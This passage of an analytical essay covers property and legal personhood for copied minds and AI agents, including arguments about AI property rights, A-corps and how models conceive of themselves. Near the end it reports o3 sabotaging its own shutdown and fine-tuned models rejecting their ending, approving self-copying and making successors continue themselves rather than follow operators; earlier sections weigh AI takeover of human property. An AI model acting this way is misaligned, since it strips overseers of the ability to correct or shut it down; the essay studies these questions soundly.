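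| Rule | First instance's net worth | Second instance's net worth | What the bank can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original keeps all | £180,000 | £0 | £120,000 from the first only |
| Equal division | £90,000 | £90,000 | £60,000 from each |
| Joint ownership | £180,000 shared | £180,000 shared | £120,000 in total, from either |
| Prior contract | As agreed | As agreed | As the law or the bank's own contract provides |

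If the original keeps everything, the bank's position hardly changes and the tenants know whom to pay. But the two instances may be as alike as the bicycles, so the rule depends on a log of which process started first. If Ada's hosting company moves her between machines by copying her file and deleting the old one, the original was deleted long ago. In a symmetrical split like that of Parfit's divided man, neither instance is the original. The rule also leaves the second instance with an adult's memories and needs but no money. It encourages fraud too, because if Ada owed more than she owned, she could copy herself, delete the original and carry on as the copy, free of debt.

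Equal division is fairer to the second instance, but anyone who stole a copy of Ada's file and started it would control an instance that owned half her house. The law could exclude unauthorised copies from the division and let them sue the thief instead, but the copy did nothing wrong and the thief may have no money. Repeated copying also breaks up estates quickly. If every instance copied itself once in each of ten rounds, there would be 1,024 instances, each with about £176, and the bank would have to collect about £117 from each.

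Joint ownership protects the bank best, because the bank can pursue either instance for the whole debt. It works less well for the owners, who would both have to agree before selling the house. Agreeing is easy on the first day but may be impossible once they have lived apart for ten years. In one common form of joint ownership in English law, the survivor takes everything when a co-owner dies, so each instance would gain £90,000 by having the other deleted.

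A contract that Ada makes before copying avoids most of these problems. She has a reason to be fair, since both instances will live with the result, unless she is confident that she will "be" the first one. The contract can't waive the second instance's claim against being put in danger, but it can settle who gets the property, because the second instance has no prior claim to half a house, just as heirs have no claim to a particular legacy before somebody leaves it to them. Ada can't bargain away the bank's rights, and an employer might press her to sign a contract that left all her copies destitute. The most reasonable arrangement therefore seems to be a prior contract with two legal limits: every copy gets enough to live on, and the bank can collect the old debt from any instance that received part of the estate.

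An AI that only has to refrain from taking the house just needs to know that the house belongs to one or both of the Adas and not to the AI. If it wants permission to enter, it can ask both. But it does have to work out who owns what when it has a positive task, such as paying over the rent or returning stolen goods.

### Persons who run on someone else's property

Ada may not own the computer she runs on. If a hosting company owns it, the company's rights on Honoré's list include the right to destroy the machine, and doing so without warning could kill her. A human landlord can't demolish a house with a tenant inside, but he can usually evict her first, because she can walk out in her own body. Ada can leave only if another machine is ready to receive her. Her claim not to be killed therefore has to limit the company's ownership at least until she can move. A workable law would probably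 require the company to give her notice and a complete copy of her file.

Locke wrote that everyone has a property in his own person, and the idea of self-ownership has had defenders ever since. Ada needs the rights to possess, use and manage herself, without her creditors being able to seize her and probably without the power to sell herself. If she owned herself as Maya owns a bicycle, both the seizure and the sale would be possible.

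It is also unclear exactly what Ada would own. Suppose she rents a software module that lets her speak French and uses it for twenty years, during which she marries a Frenchman. If she stops paying, the firm that owns the module will want it back. Under property rules, the firm would be ending a lease, but Ada would lose the language she speaks with her husband and perhaps the ability to understand many of her own memories.

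Bostrom and Shulman observe that when software is a digital mind, pirating it can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. A thief who copies Ada's file takes nothing from her, and she may never find out, but a second Ada wakes up on the thief's machine and remembers being free. Copying Ada is physically much the same as copying Maya's photographs. An AI that left emulations out of its definition of "person" would treat the copying as a breach of copyright at worst.

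Piracy could also ruin the copies who stay free. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies might live off the intellectual property they embody. If 100 copies of a skilled tax adviser earn their living from that skill, a pirate could destroy their income by running 10,000 more and charging clients little more than the cost of electricity. A state's wealth might consist largely of such minds and be vulnerable to a single theft.

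For these reasons, Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run such minds, including private computers. This would greatly limit the owner's right to possess. To reduce the intrusion, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access, report any crime and then erase its memories of the visit. Everyone could check its source code. The inspector would presumably have claims too, including a say in whether its memories are erased.

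### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI ownership

At present AI systems are things that people own. Some writers want to make future AIs owners instead, mainly to protect human beings. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give the most detailed argument. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reason roughly as follows:

1. An AI as capable as a human will probably have somewhat different goals from its owner, who may lawfully switch it off or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to strike first.
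2. Both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustrative numbers, each gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does.
3. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.
4. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Suppose each bargain is worth 3 to both sides.
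5. Bargains can go on indefinitely, but an attack ends them. After 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.
6. AIs therefore need the right to make contracts. They also need property rights, to keep what they earn, and the right to sue people who damage them.

This only requires AIs to respond to incentives, whether or not they are conscious. The law already gives the same rights to corporations.

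The fifth step is weaker than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more bargains are needed. But if each bargain is worth a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted by more than 0.06% per bargain would do better to attack, however long trade might continue. With one bargain a day, that limit corresponds to a discount of about 20% a year, which a patient AI could easily stay within. With one a month, it is about 0.7% a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument works only if trade is frequent or valuable and AIs are patient. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that mutual attack remains stable even in their improved game, because a side that expects an attack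 still does best to attack.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour but would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise hire them to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

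The proposal would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves. With that right, AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over, and if the copies coordinated easily, they might no longer gain from keeping the peace. So the proposal would let AIs own money and land but not give them full control over copying their own code.

### Assadi's argument from precedent

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, tries to do without the premise about human labour. Guive Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. His argument has these steps:

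1. Secure property lets people plan and gives them a reason to work and invest.
2. When a powerful group robs a weaker one, everyone else fears being next. They work and invest less, so even the robbers find less to buy.
3. An AI that owns property and trades with other owners shares in this loss.
4. There will be many AIs of different abilities, and most can expect newer ones to overtake them.
5. Such AIs will therefore leave human property alone, even if humans no longer do any useful work.

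Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mostly because doing so would damage everyone's confidence in their own property. He also cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where the government seized most land and factories and, by his account, industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

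The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about on his podcast, in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi imagined weak, middling and strong AIs. He argued that if the stronger ones dispossess humans for being useless, the weak AIs will see that they could be next, because they too will be useless one day. He added that if AIs could avoid this by constantly upgrading themselves, humans might be able to do the same. Filan thought that AIs would be easier to upgrade than humans, and Assadi replied that emulated humans should have similar advantages.

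Filan then supposed that the best AIs already did 60% of the work and could never become obsolete. Assadi thought they would still hesitate, because the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. But the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured machines. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror who replaces a country's digital minds gains its production, which killing a human population would destroy. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centres, which are easier to wreck than land. Whether that threat would deter the best AIs depends on how well they could secure the machines.

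### Dodos, hens and a city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill us. They reject this kind of reassurance in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They first doubt that there would be many competing AIs, because one might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They also argue that even if many AIs respected each other's property, those AIs wouldn't have to respect ours. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him.

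The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. According to the supplement, humans would soon hold nearly all the power, though it doesn't predict how the arrangement would end. AIs would need a general rule against theft less, because they might inspect each other's minds to check for trustworthiness.

Assadi answers that we don't trade with animals because they can't understand an offer, whereas humans and AIs can talk to each other. In an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the wages to them. He also argues that parties who differ greatly in sophistication can still respect each other's property when they start out in the same legal system. For example, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though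 he may never understand how Amazon works.

Filan pressed Assadi on pigs, which seem to understand in some sense that they don't want to die. Assadi said that animals don't observe a rule against killing, so there is no reciprocity. Filan noticed that this doesn't really fit Assadi's own argument, which is that the strong spare the weak because they fear what someone stronger will do to them. If that's the reason, it shouldn't matter whether the weak have earned it, and people who expect superhuman AI should stop eating pigs to set a good example. Assadi said that most people had never thought about this, and that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan had the impression that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian, though a larger share of them are than in the general population. People seem to have little fear of setting a precedent when the victims look so different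 from them.

The ice-cream seller is also a poor test, because police and courts, not Amazon, keep the peace on the beach, and they do so on behalf of millions of people much like the seller.

Assadi points out that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He regards Tasmania as the clearest case of total dispossession that benefited the conquerors, and attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared property system or any authority to negotiate with. The Cherokee are a harder case for him. They had treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and adopted a similar form of government, but the Jackson administration still removed them. Assadi calls this irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. But the removal shows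 that a shared system may not protect people if the stronger party can clearly single them out as a group.

### Whether AIs would see humans as fellow owners

Suppose AIs take everything humans own. Every other owner then has to work out what rule the robbers were following. It might have been "rob humans", "rob anyone who does no work" or "rob anyone weaker than you". All three fit what happened, but an AI could be robbed only under the last two.

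Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI with wealth W would then have W/(1 − h). If the precedent adds a chance p that this AI later loses everything, its expected wealth after the seizure is W(1 − p)/(1 − h), which is more than W exactly when p is smaller than h. This calculation leaves out losses from fighting, damage to the economy and any kindness towards humans, all of which make seizure less attractive.

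A 2% risk of being next is enough to deter such an AI if humans own 1% of everything, but almost nothing will deter it if they own 90%. The two sides of the debate assume different values of h. The mice own most of their city, whereas Assadi expects AIs to earn and invest until they hold most of the world's property and humans live off a small remainder, much like Hanson's retirees. His argument is fairly strong once that has happened. But humans own nearly everything today, so h has to fall a long way first, and AIs may become powerful enough to seize human property before it does.

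The value of p depends on how AIs classify owners. It is high for an Ohioan who considers robbing Alaska, because nothing important distinguishes the two states' citizens, and close to zero for someone who takes an egg from a hen. AIs that consider robbing humans would fall somewhere in between. The line between carbon and silicon is easy to see, and AIs that could read each other's minds might be able to confirm that their allies meant to rob only humans. Assadi doubts that they could, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

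Emulations would blur the line between humans and AIs. Filan said he would count an emulation of a human as a human, yet it would run on the same chips as an AI and might be just as easy to copy. In a world with emulations, partly emulated minds and companies that humans and AIs owned together, the rule "only AIs may own things" would be hard to state, and many owners would have reason to worry about whether it excluded them. A gradual transition would produce more of these intermediate cases than a sudden one. Assadi also thinks gradual integration matters, and he admits that property rights would do little against a single AI that rapidly overtook everyone. He put the risk of extinction or something similar at roughly 5 to 10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

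Copying makes it harder to say how many owners there are. *If Anyone Builds It* treats instances as parts of one AI if they work towards the same end, however many there are. A million instances of one model might hold a million bank accounts and still pose no threat to each other. The argument from precedent requires many owners with conflicting interests, and counting accounts or running processes won't show whether such owners exist.

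AIs might also exclude humans from ownership without stealing anything. Suppose a legislature dominated by AIs passed a law under which owners forfeit any asset if they fail to answer a legal notice within one second. The law would apply equally to everyone and mention neither humans nor AIs, but fast AIs could easily comply while humans would legally lose their homes. An AI whose rule against theft defined ownership by current law could then take the houses without breaking that rule.

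## Corporations and AI agents as persons in law

The law decides who can own property, and the persons it recognizes have never been exactly the same as human beings. Roman law treated slaves as property. Modern law treats companies, churches and governments as persons, and New Zealand has made a river a legal person. An AI that took its definition of "person" from the law would protect some things that can't feel anything, and in a slave society it would have left enslaved people unprotected.

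### What a corporation can and cannot do

Most legal systems recognise two kinds of person, as Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). Natural persons have that status because they are human, while juridical persons, most commonly corporations, have it because the law grants it. A bakery that is a company can own its ovens, rent its shop and borrow from a bank in its own name. It can sue a supplier, and a customer can sue it. If every shareholder, manager and baker is replaced, the company still owes the bank the loan. But it can't vote in an election, get married or go to prison.

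So the bakery has some of an adult's rights and duties without the rest. The legal theorist Visa Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of such parts. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, hold a similar view, with more emphasis on how freely societies can rearrange the bundle. A newborn baby has a different selection of parts from a company:

| | Adult | Newborn baby | Company |
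|---|---|---|---|
| Can own property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can sign contracts | Yes | Only through a guardian | Only through authorised people |
| Can go to prison | Yes | No | No |
| Can vote in public elections | Usually | No | No |
| Has a right to life | Yes | Yes | No |

This is much like Honoré's account of ownership, in which someone can lack several of the usual rights and still be the owner. Not all lawyers accept that personhood works this way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes a New York judge who held that, for the purpose of having rights, an entity either is a person or isn't, with no "in-between" position. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the judge was asking whether something can hold rights at all, and the bundle theory is mainly about which rights it holds.

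A company can act only through human beings. To decide whether a bakery ordered a ton of flour, a court asks whom the shareholders elected as directors, whom the directors appointed as managers, and whether those managers authorized the person who placed the order. Delaware, the American state where many large companies register, requires every director to be a natural person. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means making the people behind a company pay, for instance when they used it to commit fraud.

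Theorists disagree about what a company is, and Chesterman describes three main answers. The first treats it as shorthand for a web of agreements among people. The second treats it as an artificial being that exists only because the state created it. The third holds that it acquires interests of its own, and a few philosophers think it can even be a moral person. Only the third would give an AI any reason to think that closing a company wrongs the company itself, not just the people who depend on it.

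### Which sense of "person" a rule needs

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, explain how differently the law treats corporate and human persons. A state creates a corporation by registering it and may dissolve it at its discretion. When a child is born, the state only records a person who already exists. The child would still be a person if someone tore up the birth certificate, though they might be unable to go to school or get a passport.

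A rule against harming persons therefore needs the moral sense of "person". If an AI used the legal sense, it would have to treat an accountant who closes an empty company as having killed someone. In a fire, it might weigh a dozen companies registered at an address against one cleaner inside the building. It could also create persons by registering companies, and a thousand new companies could then outweigh the residents of a village. Closing a company can do serious harm, but the harm falls on people, such as bakers who lose their wages, so an AI that protects moral persons would already count it.

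A rule against taking a person's property needs the legal sense of "person". An AI that accepted only moral persons as owners could empty an incorporated bakery's bank account without breaking the rule, because the money belongs to the company. It might try to trace the money to the company's human owners, but this quickly becomes difficult. A pension fund with a million members may own some of the shares, and a charity has no owners at all. It is simpler to accept that a company can own things.

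A rule about consent has to cover both senses of "person", because a patient consents to surgery for herself and a company consents to a sale through an officer with the authority to agree to it. A designer who used a single definition of "person" in all three rules would get at least one of them wrong.

The legal sense of "person" is much easier for an AI to apply than the moral sense, because companies are listed in public registers and moral persons are not. But a legislature can change legal status quickly, so an AI that also used it for the rule against harm would stop protecting anyone whose status the legislature removed.

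### Usefulness and moral worth

Chesterman sorts the arguments for making AI systems legal persons into two groups. Instrumental arguments are based on convenience, as when the law lets a company sign a lease so that its thousand shareholders don't have to. Inherent arguments are based on what the entity deserves. He concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

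Leibo and colleagues argue on practical grounds for treating some AIs as legal persons. They imagine an AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Their remedy comes from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it if nobody comes forward to pay. A court could similarly seize an ownerless AI's money or "arrest" its software. The AI would need what they call an address, a stable name or registration that lets people find it and hold it to account. It would not need a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

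Leibo and colleagues borrow this approach from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities often split up the rights of ownership, so that a farmer might be allowed to use a field but not sell it. Legislators could split up personhood in the same way. They might give one AI mainly duties, as with the ship, and another mainly protections, as with New Zealand's Whanganui River, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has talked for decades with an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries. The family might come to feel they owe it care.

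Alexander, Simon and Pinard argue that suing a ship lets a court bind everyone with an interest in it, including owners nobody can find, and doesn't require treating the ship as a person. American courts have also heard cases against goods, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, without thinking that the goods had rights. If this reading is right, the ship cases give less support to AI personhood than they seem to, because a court might be able to seize an ownerless AI's assets without treating the AI as a person.

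Chesterman worries mainly that people would use artificial persons to avoid liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of whether the most advanced robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. He also thinks the comparison with companies fails, because a company's decisions can be traced to human beings, whereas even an AI's makers may not understand what it did. AI systems can already trade without being persons, since the law treats a program's deal as its user's deal, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The objection that an AI person could not pay damages is strong, but a legislature could meet it by requiring any AI person to carry insurance. Chesterman recommends compulsory financial security for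 AI systems without making them persons.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard also oppose corporate-style personhood for advanced AI, but for nearly the opposite reason. They want the law's rules to make sense together. They think today's AI systems should remain objects, because calling them persons would cause more confusion than it removed. But future robots may closely resemble people, and their owners may want to marry them, free them or leave them money, which nobody can legally do with an object. Corporate-style personhood would help with some of these cases, but the rights it gives can be revoked, and Alexander and her co-authors don't think a company can ever turn into a natural person. They tentatively conclude that the law should recognise a small class of very humanlike AI systems as natural persons, with rights to life and due process that no government could withdraw for convenience.

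The main attraction of this argument is that it doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness. But it applies only to systems that are "suitably individuated", meaning that a court can tell where one ends and the next begins, and this condition is hard for software to meet.

### Personhood without feeling

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person, whereas most writers on the moral status of AI ask whether it can feel anything. *Artificial Persons* starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with two "moral powers" counts as a full and equal member of society. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. The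 paper argues that neither power requires feeling.

They don't think that any current system has these powers, or that the powers will appear by accident, but engineers might soon be able to build them in. They see four possible responses:

- Add a requirement of feeling to Rawls's account. They think this would defeat its purpose, because the account was meant to avoid disputed theories of the mind.
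- Abandon the account altogether.
- Treat artificial persons exactly like human ones. This ignores how differently the two exist and continue through time.
- Accept that they are persons and work out afresh what each kind owes the other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively choose this.

An obvious objection is that suffering matters most. They reply that nobody thinks our duties to other people consist only of sparing them pain. That is true of human beings, but every person we know of can also suffer. A rule against harm could still protect the plans and relationships of a person who couldn't suffer, but if its designer had defined harm as pain or injury, it would give that person no protection.

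Chesterman would require a machine to show that it experiences the world before the law recognised it for its own sake. When campaigners asked New York judges to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, one court applied a different test and refused because chimpanzees can't take on duties in return for rights. Critics pointed out that babies can't take on duties either. By the court's reasoning, an AI that reliably kept its promises but felt nothing would have a better claim to personhood than a chimpanzee that could suffer.

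### Laws against AI personhood and the off-switch

A legislature could also rule out AI personhood in advance. One option Chesterman lists is a statute under which only human beings and their institutions can be legal persons. Utah passed a law of this kind, H.B. 249, in 2024. Alexander, Simon and Pinard cite it as an example of a law stipulating that AI systems are not persons.

Such a law may do little about an AI that runs a company. The company is the legal person in that case, so a ban on AI persons might not apply. Delaware requires directors to be human, which would at least keep the AI off the board. The ban also could not settle who is a moral person. If some future AI were one, deleting it would harm it as much in Utah as anywhere else.

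One argument for such bans is safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, among others, have worried that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon see no difficulty for AI systems with corporate status, because governments can already dissolve corporations. For AI systems recognised as natural persons, they distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. American law already allows quarantine, pretrial detention and involuntary hospital commitment, so they argue that it could also allow reversible suspension, subject to safety reviews.

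This fits the cautious rule of pausing and storing a copied mind rather than deleting it. Storage protects the AI only if the person is something the file preserves. If the person were the running process, stopping it for good and starting another from the same file might not bring that person back.

### Weights, instances and other candidates

The weights, one instance and all the instances together aren't the only things an AI agent might be. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, summarises six candidates that Douglas and colleagues identified earlier in the year. Each would end in different circumstances:

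| Candidate | What it is | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers fixed by training | When nobody has a copy |
| Instance | One running process with its context | When the process stops |
| Collective | Many instances taken together | When the last of them stops |
| Lineage | A series of models and their successors | When no member is left |
| Character | A recognisable way of responding | When nothing responds that way |
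| Situated system | A model with its memory, tools and instructions | When someone dismantles the set-up |

Ordinary conversation with an AI doesn't settle the matter. Loi asks why regular users of Anthropic's Claude can read an unfamiliar passage and remark that it is "so Claude". He compares this to hearing a new guitar solo and recognising David Gilmour's style. The listener has recognised a way of playing, but an expert imitator might be playing. Similarly, another model or a human parodist can sound like Claude. Loi presents his account as a hypothesis and hasn't tested whether people can still recognise Claude's style once familiar catchphrases are removed.

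An AI's character would make a poor defendant, since many systems can share it at once and it can't be billed. It may still matter to someone with an AI companion. The user may feel that the same friend is still there if the company replaces the model but keeps the character, and may grieve if the company changes the character, even if the model stays the same.

The candidates also matter for the Rawls-based view of persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls's two powers belong to someone over a complete life. An instance that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but they think it is much less clear that it could be a person.

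### Thin and thick identity

Lawyers have a practical reason to count AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A man accepts an app's offer to speed up his home internet. An AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and no one admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

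Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of AI identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who is behind an account. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

They don't think thin identity is enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be absurd for the law to punish only Walmart. The company usually can't foresee or prevent such a crime, but the employee can choose not to commit it. AI agents likewise make many decisions that no human reviews. As in Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights, the agents needn't be conscious for penalties to work, as long as they respond to incentives.

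A penalty works only if it falls on the right unit, as an example with identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to stop Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter either of them. The twins are two agents in the first case and effectively one in the second, although their bodies are the same in both. To count AI agents this way, a court would have to know their goals, which nobody can yet read reliably from a model's weights.

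### How an A-corp is meant to work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that would make AI systems sort themselves. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it:

1. The owners register the A-corp publicly under their own names. It can own property, make contracts and be sued.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. An action legally counts as the A-corp's if it carries a valid signature from that key or from a permission issued with it.
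3. The manager gives other AI systems limited permissions. One may look at the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
4. Banks and other businesses check each signature against a public register, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.
5. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim can sue it and take its assets. It can't plead that one of its AI systems exceeded its instructions.

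This deals with thin identity fairly directly, because every signed action can be traced to the registered owners. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, but courts could still pierce the corporate veil and hold them personally liable.

Thick identity is supposed to follow from the manager's incentives. Whatever an AI's goal, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. Suppose one instance of a model is told to book a customer's flight to Istanbul and another is told to book it to Copenhagen. They have identical weights but may compete for the same budget. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it won't give the Copenhagen instance full control. It might let the Copenhagen instance look up taxis to the airport, and add permissions once it has reason to trust that instance. Managers would therefore share real power only with AI systems that had the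 same goals.

Some would misjudge this and give full control to a rival. Both would then hurry to spend the A-corp's money on their own projects until it could no longer pay for the computers it ran on. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those whose managers wanted the same things. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law would end up with units it could count and punish, without anyone having to decide whether an agent is its weights or an instance.

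Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, which provides some of the legal groundwork for A-corps. But Arbel and colleagues don't want A-corps to copy the anonymity of the blockchain systems behind those organisations.

### Objections to the A-corp

The incentive depends on the AI manager having something to lose. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that human owners who didn't share the AI's goals could take all the profits as dividends and close the company. A fine would then mostly take money the AI would never have used. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might let the AI spend part of the profits on its own goals as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, the sorting would work much less well than they expect.

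Bankruptcy is also slow to remove badly organised A-corps. An A-corp whose managers disagree may do a lot of damage before its money runs out, and its victims will find little left to claim. Bankruptcy removes incoherent A-corps rather than malicious ones, so a well-run criminal A-corp could last for years unless the police caught it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that governments should ban companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly to criminals. Arbel and colleagues answer that criminals will use AI agents anyway, and that registered agents are easier to trace.

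That answer holds only if it is hard for unregistered agents to operate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian can't check the registration of a vehicle that is about to hit her, and someone buying illegal goods would prefer not to know who the seller is. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require registration of AI agents that deal with the public, and to penalize businesses that fail to check it.

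Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until its A-corp was rich enough to defy the law. Arbel and colleagues reply that the state could see and confiscate the A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would want to defend the legal order they profit from. The first reply works only while the state is stronger than the A-corp. The second depends on the same claims about mutual restraint as the argument that property rights for AI would protect humans. Arbel and colleagues also accept that A-corps might come to hold much of the economy, and they rely on human voters to tax and regulate the A-corps.

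An AI bound by a rights constraint could use the register of A-corps to find out who owned the money and who could agree to a contract, but not whom it might harm by shutting a system down. Arbel and colleagues suggest treating the survival of the A-corp as the survival of the agent, so that stopping one instance inside it wouldn't count as shutting the agent down. That definition is sensible for contracts and debts. But if an instance turned out to be a moral person, ending it would still be a killing, even if the A-corp kept trading.

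### Teaching models what "I" refers to

Asking the AI might help identify the right unit. What a model treats as itself seems to affect what it does. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Some models also resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy.

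Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this by changing what models say they are. They trained five variants of each of five open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek and Gemma. One variant learned that it was its weights, another that it was a single running instance, and the others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each variant trained on 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was and when it would end. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so no answer stated that ending would be bad.

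They then gave the models written scenarios and asked them to choose among labelled options, usually 64 times per scenario. In one set, a maintainer proposed to end one thing, such as the weights or the running process, while everything else about the model stayed the same. On average, each kind of variant rejected the ending of what it had learned it was more often than the original models did. In others, the maintainer proposed to replace the model with an identical or an unrelated system, or to make a copy of it that would do no useful work. The table gives averages over the five models:

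| What the model learned it was | Change in rejecting its own ending | Called an identical deployment "me" | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement | Approved copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | n/a | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
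| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The answers about identical deployments are the least surprising, because the training text for the weights variant stated that anything with the same weights is "you". The 70% therefore mostly measures how well the models learned that statement. The rejections are more interesting, because the models had learned what would count as their end but not that they should mind it. Models that identified with their family rejected the end of the family more often, but became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject each of the other changes, including the end of their own running process.

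Hao and Ho are most concerned about copying. Approval of self-copying roughly tripled in the four variants whose "self" could exist in several places at once. But those variants also became more willing to copy an unrelated system, which the original models never approved, and that increase was more than half as large as the increase for self-copying. The training seems to have made the models more accepting of copying in general, with a smaller added preference for copying themselves.

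In another scenario, the models configured a more capable successor. The original models chose to have it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose this only 41 to 46% of the time, and about as often made the successor a continuation of themselves. Hao and Ho describe continuation as going against the operator's instruction. But their summary of the scenario lists it as one of three options the model may select, so choosing it is weaker evidence of disobedience than their description suggests.

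Each model in these experiments answered a single hypothetical message and could not delete or copy anything. Hao and Ho acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not attempts to act, so a model's answer about deletion may not predict whether it would resist being deleted. They also trained each variant only once, with a light method of adjusting the weights, and didn't test whether the effects would survive further training.

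The experiments show that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's account of what it is. Depending on slight differences in training, the same original model will describe an identical deployment as itself or as something else. Its answer is therefore poor evidence about which unit, if any, is a moral person, but it may be better evidence about which penalties would work. An agent that identified with its running process might not be deterred much by a fine that its A-corp would pay next year, so Arbel and colleagues' suggestion to train AI systems as parts of a particular A-corp could matter a good deal.

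Developers could also use such training for their own convenience. A company that wanted to delete instances without complaint could teach its models to identify with their model family, and the models would then object to deletion less often. An AI required to respect consent should give very little weight to the models' agreement to deletion, just as it should to the agreement of workers whose employer has engineered them to say yes.

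## Defining a person by a causal boundary

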